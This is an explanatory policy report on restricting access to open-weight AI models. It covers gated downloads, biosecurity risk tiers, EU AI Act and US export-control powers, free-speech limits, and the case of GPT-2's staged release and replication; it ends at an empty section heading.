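# Partial Access Controls for Open-Source AI Models

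## What can be restricted in an open-source AI model

An open-source AI model is one that anyone may obtain, use, modify and redistribute. Developers usually publish these models on a hosting platform, a site that stores models and lets people download them. The best known is Hugging Face. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) puts the number of text-generating models there at more than 200,000. A regulator that finds one of these models dangerous can seek its withdrawal, which stops further supply. It can also seek a milder measure called a partial access control, which limits who may obtain the model, which parts they may obtain, for what purposes or on what terms. The model remains available to everyone who meets the limit.

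A model has separable parts, and its developer can publish or withhold each one. Many models that people call open-source are already released without some of these parts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, most public releases are better described as "open-weight", since their developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) but not the training code or data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, makes the same distinction. It classes OLMo 3 as fully open, with weights, data and training recipes all public, and Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5 as open-weight. Definitions of open source differ on whether the training data must also be public. A regulator's order to withhold training data would not affect releases that already leave it out.

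### Code, training data and weights

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) divides a model into three main artefacts: code, datasets and weights.

The code includes training code, which produces the model from data, and inference code, which runs the finished model to turn a user's input into an output. It also defines the architecture, which is how the model's numbers combine. Someone with only the code has the model's design but nothing the model learned from data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) points out that this can still be enough to judge a developer's contribution to the field, for example when a journal considers a paper. Carter and Butchello wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

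Training data are the examples from which the model learned. For a large language model, they consist of trillions of tokens, which are small units of text. Someone who has only the data can search them for errors or for private and illegal material, and can train a different model on them, as often happens. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) reports that many later datasets and models, including Meta's LLaMA, drew on The Pile, a public dataset of 1,346 gigabytes.

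The weights hold the result of training. According to a 2024 report on open weights by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, a model turns an input such as a prompt into an output, and the weights determine what that output contains. The weights are a very large file of numbers, and nobody can query the model until inference code loads them into the right architecture. This offers little protection because free software libraries supply the necessary code for common architectures. A person who has the weights of a conventional model can usually find the rest.

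Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) note in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that anyone with a trained model's architecture, weights and inference code can use it. They can run it privately, copy it, give it away, or fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). All of this takes far less skill and computing power than building a model from scratch. Users can also remove built-in safeguards from downloaded weights.

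With both the code and the training data, a competent user with enough computing power can eventually train a model of equivalent performance. Carter and Butchello conclude that publishing both restricts access only where training is prohibitively expensive. This is true of the leading general-purpose models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop according to the *International AI Safety Report*. But a small biological model may be cheap to train, in which case publishing its code and data is close to publishing the model itself. Seger and colleagues observe that releasing the code used to clean and load the data also makes the weights easier to reproduce.

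Releasing weights and training data without code mostly interests auditors, who can compare a model's output with its training data. They still need inference code to run the model, but that code is usually easy to find, so this kind of release provides nearly as much access as a full one.

People who have a copy of a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that, at early 2025 prices, the largest Llama 3.1 model needed at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000 in total, not including servers. Cost already keeps some people from running the biggest models on their own machines, although they can rent computing power instead. It does little to limit the use of small models, and the same comparison includes one with eight billion parameters, derived from DeepSeek's R1, that runs on a personal computer.

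### A gated download from request to local copy

Users can download a gated model only after meeting a condition, such as giving information, accepting terms or obtaining approval. Hugging Face's guide *Gated models* describes the steps.

1. The developer switches gating on, since models on the platform are ungated by default, and chooses between automatic and manual approval.
2. The user logs in, opens the model's page in a browser and finds a request form. The form always passes on a username and email address. The developer can add questions about employer, country or intended use, and a box to tick in acceptance of terms.
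3. The user submits the form. Under automatic approval the files open at once. Under manual approval the request waits for the developer, and a user whom the developer rejects cannot ask again. Meta's *Hugging Face* page, which covers the company's Llama models, tells applicants to expect a review of up to a few days and then an email.
4. The user requests the files, either from the logged-in browser or through a script that carries a token, a digital key tied to the account. The platform checks the authorisation and sends them.
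5. The files arrive on the user's own disk, where the model runs without any further contact with the platform or the developer.

The developer can block a user at any time, including after approval in step 3. The last chance to refuse access is in step 4, after the platform receives the authenticated request and before it sends the files. Blocking the account later prevents another download but does not affect the copy already on the user's disk.

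Gating restricts access less than the word may suggest to a regulator. When approval is automatic, everyone who completes the form gets access, so the gate does little more than collect names. The platform also grants access only to individuals, not to whole organisations, so it is unclear who else in a company uses the copy that one employee downloaded.

With hosted access, by contrast, the model runs on someone else's servers, the user never holds the weights, and the host can decline any prompt.

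### Between open release and withdrawal

The partial controls fall under four heads:

- **Identity verification** checks that the person or organisation asking for a model is who they say they are.
- **Purpose screening** judges whether the applicant has a legitimate reason to use it.
- **A redistribution undertaking** is the recipient's promise not to pass the model on, or to pass it only to approved people.
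- **Choice of artefact** settles which of the code, data and weights to supply, and whether to offer hosted access in place of the weights.

Identity verification and purpose screening take place before the files are released. An agreement restricting redistribution has to work after release, when nobody may be monitoring compliance. The choice of which artefact to release determines what recipients can pass on, so this control depends least on their honesty.

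The idea that release comes in degrees goes back to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which replaced the choice between open and closed with six levels. From least to most open, they are fully closed (nobody outside the developer can use the system), gradual or staged release, hosted access, API access (through an application programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model), downloadable access, and fully open (every component is public). More open release makes a system easier for outsiders to audit and study but makes its risks harder for the developer to control.

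Solaiman treats gating as a separate choice that a developer can add to hosted, API or downloadable access. Solaiman calls it unreliable for downloadable models, because researchers share logins or send the weights to colleagues, but still considers it a worthwhile barrier. Solaiman defines a fully open system as one without a gate, so a model is no longer fully open if a regulator requires gating, even if every component remains obtainable.

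Partial access controls fall in the middle of this gradient, but they differ from Solaiman's account in who decides. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that several release proposals of the period, including Solaiman's and that of Seger and colleagues, describe choices that developers make about their own systems. It proposes that regulating bodies administer the tiers instead.

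### The NTI framework

A gradient lists the access options but doesn't show which one suits a given model. Carter and Butchello offer a rule for one field, biological AI tools, which they define as tools trained on biological data to give predictions, insights or designs related to biology. They drew on interviews with developers, funders and other experts, and on a workshop in September 2025. Under their rule, access depends on how risky the tool is and on whether the user receives the full model (code, data and weights) or only hosted access through an API.

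The four risk levels reflect how suited a tool's capabilities are to misuse. A tool's level can also be raised if it was trained on new experimental data that are not public, can produce designs unlike any previously documented, or is useful across a wide range of organisms. The table gives an example and the access rules for each level.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may have hosted access |
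|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | All users | All users |
| 2, low | Broad model trained on diverse protein or genome sequences, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | All users |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity, and is unlikely to work for other viruses | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
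| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with new experimental data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool |

From level 2 upwards, hosted access has the same conditions as full access to a model one level lower, because a host can watch for unusual patterns of use, keep the safeguards in place and refuse requests, and so needs to know less about each user at the start. Limits on sharing full copies tighten as the risk rises. Recipients of a level 2 tool may pass it only to other identifiable, legitimate users, and recipients at levels 3 and 4 may not pass it on.

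Every level in the table lets at least some people have the full model, and even the most dangerous tools are available to some people with a suitable project. A regulator that thinks some weights should never leave the developer's servers will need a fifth level or a different framework.

Assigning levels is the weak part of this approach. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that there are no best practices for it, and that many developers lack both the biosecurity expertise and the money for a full assessment. Their examples also suggest that a model's level may change. The broad sequence model is at level 2 partly because nobody has validated it experimentally, and a later laboratory study could raise its level without any change to the files people had already downloaded.

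The discount for hosted access should carry over to general-purpose models, since it depends on the host's ability to monitor and refuse requests, not on anything specific to biology. The conditions on users transfer less well. A specialised biological tool has a fairly small audience, mostly scientists with an institution behind them, whereas a general-purpose model has users of every kind, few of whom are interested in its dangerous capabilities. Requiring all of them to have a professional affiliation would exclude many people in order to stop a few. Özcan and colleagues also want tiered release for advanced general-purpose models, with openness depending on demonstrated safety, but they found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when such a model is safe to release.

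### Before first release and afterwards

The same control has very different effects depending on when it starts. Before first release, the developer holds every copy, so the control applies to everyone who wants the model. After an open release, it applies only to further supply from the sources that adopt it. People who already have the weights keep them and can give them to others. Retrieving or disabling those copies would be a recall, which the law treats separately from withdrawal.

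NTIA expects restrictions to be most effective on models that developers have not yet widely released. It cites Mixtral 8x7B as an example of how much control can be lost. The French company Mistral AI published that model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central operator. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, removing an already released model from hosting platforms still puts a significant barrier in front of many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can look for a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere.

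Early limits on access to a model can also fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through hosted access and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Meta's LLaMA weights also leaked.

The harder problem with acting early is getting evidence. Regulators usually want to know a model's marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what other available models and tools already allow. NTIA points out that most research on capabilities uses models that are already public, so proof that a restriction was justified may arrive only after the restriction has become much less effective. Waiting is also risky because each release may add only a little to what is already available, and the *International AI Safety Report* warns that such small increases can add up to a large one.

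Staged release lets a developer study some of a model's risks before releasing it in full. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it studied the risks with outside partners. Offering hosted access before a download serves a similar purpose, because the developer can watch how people use the model while access can still be refused. However, hosted use gives little sign of what people will do once they can alter the weights. To assess that, the regulator depends on tests of deliberately modified versions, which the developer or vetted outsiders run before the first public download.

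## Legal powers and the effect on open-source status

A regulator needs a legal power to require any of these controls, and the control it picks may change how the law treats the model. The European Union has more explicit powers than the United States. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, demand changes to them and restrict their supply. The United States has relied mainly on export control, which does not apply to weights that a developer has openly published. In both systems, a model can lose the lighter treatment that the law gives to open releases if users are banned from redistributing it.

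### How the European Commission can act against a model

The Commission's powers over AI models apply only to general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that meets these criteria but can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech or increasing image resolution, does not count. By the same reasoning, most biological design tools do not count either, so the Commission probably could not use these powers against most of the tools in the NTI framework, though it could use them against a general chatbot with extensive knowledge of virology.

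Articles 91 to 93 of the Act set out the Commission's options, which would usually come in this order.

1. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code.
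3. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission requests any measure.
4. During that dialogue, the developer of a model with systemic risk may offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.
5. Without an acceptable offer, the Commission may request measures under Article 93. It can ask the developer to comply with the Act's ordinary duties, to mitigate a systemic risk, or to restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it.

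Systemic risks are risks specific to the most advanced models and large enough to have a significant impact on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

A partial access control could be introduced at step 4 or step 5. A developer might offer to verify everyone who downloads the weights, and the Commission could make that offer legally binding without requesting a restriction. Neither article mentions verification, purpose screening or any other particular control, so the developer and the Commission would have to negotiate the design.

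The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, an official online edition of the text as it stood in July 2026, allows the Commission to request mitigation only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall is subject only to the general requirement that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the text oddly requires less evidence for the harsher measures. In practice, the EU's general principle of proportionality, which bars an authority from going further than its aim requires, should correct this. The principle also gives partial controls some legal weight, since a developer threatened with withdrawal can argue that a gate would have been enough.

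The Commission requests measures under Article 93, but under Article 101 it can fine a developer that ignores such a request, or denies access for an evaluation, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties on developers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, developers that placed a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These earlier models include many of the most widely copied open-weight models.

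The Commission can address a request only to a model's provider, which is normally its developer. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards takes far less. Article 93 therefore usually does not cover the person who publishes the modified version or the platform that hosts it. This gap has led to proposals to make hosts liable.

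### Withdrawal, recall and restriction

Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, and not for the models inside them. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after deployers have received it. Article 93 nevertheless allows the Commission to request the withdrawal or recall of "the model".

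The sensible reading is that the definitions for systems also apply to models, but a developer could dispute what a recall would then require. "Deployers" are people and organisations that use a system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A hobbyist with a copy at home would not be a deployer, so a recall under this definition would not cover that copy. A recall is also defined by what a measure aims to achieve, so a developer that wrote to every known downloader and asked them to delete the weights might claim to have carried out a recall even if nobody complied.

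The power to restrict supply has a firmer basis in the text. The Act defines "making available on the market" for general-purpose models as well as systems, and the definition covers both free and paid supply. A partial access control would use this power, which is the mildest of the three measures and the one whose meaning is least open to dispute. However, the definition only covers supply in the course of a commercial activity, so a purely academic release might fall outside it.

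### Which controls a model can carry and stay open-source

The Act relieves developers of some duties when they release a general-purpose model as open-source. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and must not charge for the model. The licence must give everyone the right to access, use, modify and redistribute it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that lacks any of these rights is not open-source. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

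Developers can require identity verification without their model losing its open-source status. The Commission takes access to mean that anyone interested has the right to obtain the model freely, but it accepts "reasonable safety and security measures, such as user verification processes", as long as they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. Solaiman is stricter and does not consider a gated model fully open.

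An access control that admits everyone who verifies their identity is easy to reconcile with a right that belongs to anyone interested. Admitting only people affiliated with a university or company is harder to justify, and the Commission gives no example of such a restriction. The developer would have to argue that the model is dangerous enough to make affiliation a fair way to distinguish between applicants. That argument is stronger for a specialised model than for a general one.

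A licence does not qualify as open-source if it allows only research or non-commercial use, but it may qualify if it forbids particular uses. The Commission allows safety-oriented terms that reasonably restrict use where it would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided that the terms are proportionate to the risk and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. A developer can therefore keep a model's open-source status while forbidding its use to design pathogens, but not while restricting it to vaccine research.

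Purpose screening, which requires applicants to show a legitimate reason before downloading, is closer to the research-only licence. It shuts out everyone who lacks an approved purpose, including people who are merely curious. A developer could defend it as a safety measure on access, comparable to verification. The guidelines do not rule out that argument but offer little support for it.

A licence that prohibits distributing the model or its components clearly does not qualify as open-source, because the Commission lists that prohibition among the disqualifying terms. Developers may require credit and may insist that recipients pass the model on under the same or comparable terms. The allowance for safety-oriented terms covers use but not distribution, so a promise to share the model only with approved people probably disqualifies a licence too.

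One possible way around this is a requirement to redistribute on comparable terms. If the original terms include identity verification, that requirement might oblige recipients to verify users too. But the Commission also expects recipients to be able to release modified versions under different terms, even closed ones, so they could easily drop the verification.

These rules weaken user verification, the only control on users that the Commission clearly accepts. A verified person who downloads an open-source model has the right to post the weights on a site that doesn't verify users, so verification identifies the first recipients and perhaps nobody after them. If a regulator requires verification for later recipients too, the model will probably lose its open-source status.

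The weights are the only artefact a developer must publish for its model to count as open-source under the Act. The developer can keep the training data and training code private, although stricter definitions of open source would then exclude the model.

The personal data a gate collects can also cause a model to lose its open-source status. The Commission treats required collection of personal data as a form of payment, unless the data are used only for the model's security and bring no commercial gain. A developer would lose the exemption if it used the email addresses from Hugging Face's request form for marketing, or the answers about intended use for product research.

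The phrase "security of the model" could also be read narrowly, as covering only protecting the model from theft or tampering. That reading might exclude user verification, which regulators ask for to protect other people from the model's users. A wider reading that includes verification is more plausible, because the Commission describes user verification as a safety and security measure, and few developers can verify anyone without personal data. A cautious developer would collect only the data the check needs and use it for nothing else. EU data protection law applies under either reading.

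### The duties that return

If a general-purpose model loses its open-source status, its developer can still legally supply it but is no longer exempt from three duties. The table follows the European Commission's account of which duties apply to whom.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | The same model after losing the status | Model with systemic risk, open-source or not |
|---|---|---|---|
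| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build the model into their products | No | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maintain a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

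The developer of a model with systemic risk owes all of these duties whether or not the model qualifies as open source, so the Commission can ask for a ban on redistribution without adding to the developer's paperwork. These are also the models for which the Commission is most likely to want access controls.

Losing open-source status matters more for smaller models. A small team outside the EU that adds research-only terms as a precaution would have to write the documentation and find a representative, while a team that released the same model without restrictions would not. This moderate burden falls on the more careful developer. The Commission could reduce it by extending its allowance for safety-oriented terms to cover who may receive a model as well as how they may use it.

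### Published weights in US export law

The US controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The regulations cover software and technology as well as physical goods. Under *Part 734* of the EAR, unclassified software or technology is "published", and so outside the regulations, once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. A developer therefore needs no export licence to put weights online for anyone to download and share.

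The condition about further dissemination creates a problem for partial controls. If recipients have to promise not to pass the weights on, then on a literal reading the weights are no longer published, and a measure meant to make the model safer would bring it under the EAR. BIS has no rule that addresses gated models directly, but it treats research the same way. The results of fundamental research are outside the regulations if the researchers intend to publish them, but can become subject to the regulations when a researcher or institution decides to keep the results restricted. An academic group that gates a biological model might have to consider export law for the first time.

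A gate without a redistribution ban is less likely to have this effect. The regulations list subscriptions open to any individual who wants one as an example of publication, and a form with automatic approval is similar. It is less certain that a form with manual approval would count as publication, particularly if the developer turns many people away.

A developer whose software is subject to the EAR does not necessarily need a licence. Most software that BIS has not listed by name can go to most destinations without one, and the developer mainly has to avoid embargoed countries and prohibited recipients. Refusing applicants from embargoed countries could still be a problem, because the Commission's guidelines give refusal based on country of origin as an example of unfair discrimination. A developer could argue that the refusal is fair because another country's law requires it, but the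 guidelines do not address this argument.

The exclusion for published material is a regulatory choice, and BIS has already made exceptions to it. Some published encryption software remains under export control, as do files posted online that a computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a firearm frame or receiver. BIS could try to write a similar exception for the weights of particular models, but it would face a constitutional challenge and could do nothing about copies already abroad.

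### From the NTIA options to the 2025 rule and its repeal

In 2024, the US government considered restricting open weights directly. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of the agency's 2024 report, compared three policies: restricting the weights, monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness.

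The first policy, restricting the release of weights, included most of the partial controls now under discussion. The government could license the firms that receive weights, require staged release, or have an agency approve a model's licence before its weights were released. NTIA thought that restrictions might make it harder to misuse models trained on biological data, and might deny rival countries models to build on. But restrictions would also slow research, including safety research, and would achieve little if other countries kept releasing comparable models. A badly chosen threshold could also miss harms that were already happening. NTIA pointed out that people make sexual abuse imagery with open models far smaller than the 10-billion-parameter minimum for its own remit.

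Monitoring was meant to avoid these drawbacks until the evidence improved. It would let the government target specific risks, but it would also require a large investment in staff and testing and impose reporting burdens on companies. Taking no action would have burdened developers least, but it would also have left the government least able to anticipate dangers. NTIA recommended monitoring, so the US government adopted no restriction on open weights.

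Six months later, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), often called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the weights were published. BIS would presumptively refuse applications except for exports to 18 allied countries and territories. It reasoned that weights are easy to copy, so even one leak would make their global spread difficult to stop.

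That reasoning applies at least as strongly to open weights, which spread without a leak, yet BIS exempted them. Its stated reasons were that it knew of no open-weight model above the threshold, judged the best open models less capable than the best closed ones, and thought the benefits of openness outweighed the risks "for now". Those benefits included safety research by small groups and specialised products such as translation software. The first two reasons depended on the state of the market in January 2025, which a single release could change.

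BIS also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since nobody would have reason to steal weights when better ones were free. Each advance in open models would therefore have narrowed the control on closed models too. The exemption applies a marginal risk standard, which is a weak restraint because each model released without review makes the standard easier for later models to meet.

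Under this rule, BIS defined closed weights as those that had not been published, and whether weights counted as published depended on whether recipients were free to share them. If a developer had let thousands of verified researchers download a model above the threshold but forbidden them to share it, its weights would probably have counted as closed. Exporting them to most countries would then have required a licence that BIS expected to refuse. The developer could have avoided this requirement by posting the weights for everyone.

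The rule never had much practical effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it, but left it in the regulations. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the original requirements were still legally in effect. In November 2026 BIS issued a new rule that, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), focuses on who can use powerful chips in data centres. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the new rule formally rescinded the earlier one and removed the export entry for model weights, effective 19 November.

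The current administration has generally favoured open weights. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, contrasted its policy with an earlier debate in Washington about banning them. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) described his remarks as opposing export controls. A White House plan for testing models before release, which Tech Brew described in August 2026, covers only closed models.

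Commerce can still impose a licence requirement on one company by letter. It did this to Anthropic in June 2026, on legal grounds that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as novel. Such a letter depends on the model being subject to the EAR, and for an open-weight model it would have to arrive before the developer published the weights. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that developers lose control once the weights are published, though Khawam thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

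Other countries' export laws could also affect the supply of open models. China has required licences for the export of some AI technologies, including personalised recommendation, since 2020. If it extended this requirement to model weights, it could stop future releases by developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba from reaching foreign users, but not the models those companies have already published.

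### Whether a licence for weights would restrict speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. If publishing weights counts as speech, a law requiring developers to get permission before publishing them would be a prior restraint, the type of speech restriction US courts are least willing to accept. The amendment binds only the government, so it does not apply when a private developer chooses to gate its own model.

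The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish a program online. Bernstein sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech. A panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999 that the restrictions were unconstitutional, but the court withdrew that opinion for a rehearing that never finished, because the government had meanwhile loosened the rules. People on both sides of the argument about model weights cite the case, but it ended without a final appellate ruling, as SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* recounts, so it is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests.

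Several groups that commented on the NTIA report wanted to extend Bernstein's argument to weights. The Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told NTIA that weights communicate information to a computer just as compiled code does, so people have a protected interest in publishing them. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, argues more broadly that language models are models of expressive activity and should count as "pure speech". Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, under which a restriction survives only if it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

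Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, rejects the comparison between weights and source code. Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another, but Rozenshtein argues that weights work mainly as instructions for machines and that nobody learns what a developer thinks by reading billions of numbers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* makes a separate argument about model outputs. If a chatbot names a favourite Beatle, everyone at the company that built it may disagree with the choice, so the answer is hard to understand as a message from one human to another. The article accepts that some laws on AI systems or their weights could be unconstitutional.

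Rozenshtein's reply is more convincing for access controls because it concerns the file that the government would restrict, not the text that the file helps to generate. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of the litigation that licensing might provoke, similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. This distinction would suit a regulator, since weights are usually what most needs restricting. Orders against publishing code, or training data that consist of human writing, would be easier to challenge.

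Courts could also take a middle course. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. Such orders face a less demanding test than strict scrutiny. A restriction on weights would fit this approach fairly well if a regulator justified it by a tested capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, but not if the regulator justified it by the opinions a model tends to express.

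Partial controls should be easier to defend than withdrawal under any of these tests, since they leave lawful users a way to get the model. But they carry their own risk, because somebody has to decide who qualifies. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing scheme include First Amendment protections regardless. The US Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where it required a prompt decision, put the burden of proof on the censor and required quick review by a judge.

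A licensing scheme for weights could meet those standards without much added burden. It would need published criteria for approving developers or downloaders, a deadline for each decision, written reasons for any refusal, and a fast way to appeal to a court. These safeguards would be useful even if the courts decided that weights are not speech, because a licensing office with no deadline can in effect withdraw a partially restricted model by leaving applications unanswered.

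## Withholding weights while offering code or hosted access

A regulator that can restrict only one part of a model will usually do best to restrict the weights, because they are the hardest part to replace. A competent programmer can rewrite missing code from a published description, but producing new weights requires a training run, which takes data, computing power and money. Carter and Butchello add that any laboratory validation of a biological model applies to its weights. Anyone who trained a substitute from the same code would have to repeat the validation to know whether it performed as well.

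Microsoft researchers withheld code instead when they released the chatbot DialoGPT in 2019. They worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that determined users could find substitutes for the missing code online. Shevlane sees a general problem with releasing partial information about a technology that has both good and bad uses, because people get either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything.

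Releasing code without weights lets outsiders check the method but not run the finished model. If the release includes the training code, they can also start building their own model.

When the training data are also public, only the cost of training keeps outsiders from building an equivalent model. This barrier is weaker than a high price makes it seem, because once one group pays for the training and publishes the weights, everyone else can download them.

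### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the text of eight million web pages. On the LAMBADA test, it correctly predicted the last word of a passage 63% of the time. The previous record was 59%.

OpenAI feared people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset, but published a research paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) concedes that some researchers could reproduce the results. The company hoped to limit who could do so initially and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

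It then released larger versions in stages. Cornell University, one of its research partners, surveyed people on how credible they found text generated by the three largest.

| GPT-2 version | Public release | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | February 2019 | None reported |
| 355 million parameters | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | August 2019 | 6.72 |
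| 1.5 billion parameters | November 2019 | 6.91 |

The last step added so little credibility that OpenAI gave this as a reason for publishing the full model.

Other groups could build a full-size model well before November. In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size version. Hugging Face had decided against releasing one, and the startup AI21 Labs had published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator. For the first six months, then, the restriction depended largely on people who could already train the model choosing not to release it.

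Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, however, published the weights of a full-size replica of GPT-2 between OpenAI's August and November releases, although neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they made it. They took the code for Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's. They rebuilt the withheld dataset from OpenAI's description by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, then removing duplicates, very short pages and non-English text.

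The training used about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided through a research programme. On most test datasets, the replica's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was similar to the original's. Gokaslan and colleagues defended the release, arguing that many others could do the same and that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

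Withholding the data inadvertently gave other developers a new, free training set, because the students published their reconstruction as OpenWebText. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) describes a surge of interest in the dataset once chatbots became popular.

OpenAI used the delay for research. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the episode, describes partners who received the model under an agreement or queried it through a secure interface. One partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so even six months was useful.

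It is hard to tell whether the delay also prevented harm. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November, but nobody knows what people would have done with the full model in February.

### How long the cost of training protects a model

GPT-2 is now far cheaper to reproduce. Willison (2026) quotes figures from OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI's original training run used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week and cost about $43,000 at 2019 prices. In January 2026, Karpathy trained a model that beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests, using eight Nvidia H100 chips for about three hours at a cost of $73. Karpathy's post, *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, attributes the saving to better hardware, software, algorithms and data.

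These figures imply that the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the same rate held for other models, training an equivalent of a model that costs C today would cost C ÷ 2.5ᵗ after t years. An equivalent of a $100 million model would cost about $1 million to train after five years and about $10,000 after ten.

The reproduction of GPT-2 may be a poor guide to how easily others could reproduce a dangerous model. Karpathy matched GPT-2's combined score, which does not guarantee that his model has every ability GPT-2 had. If a model is dangerous because of one narrow skill it learned from unusual data, cheaper computing will not reproduce that skill without the data.

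For the leading general-purpose models, the protection from withholding weights usually ends long before training becomes cheap, because a competitor that can already spend $100 million doesn't need to wait five years. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. A regulator that keeps one developer's weights private should expect to gain months, or perhaps two years, unless it can also restrict comparable models from other developers.

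### AlphaFold 3 and its open reproductions

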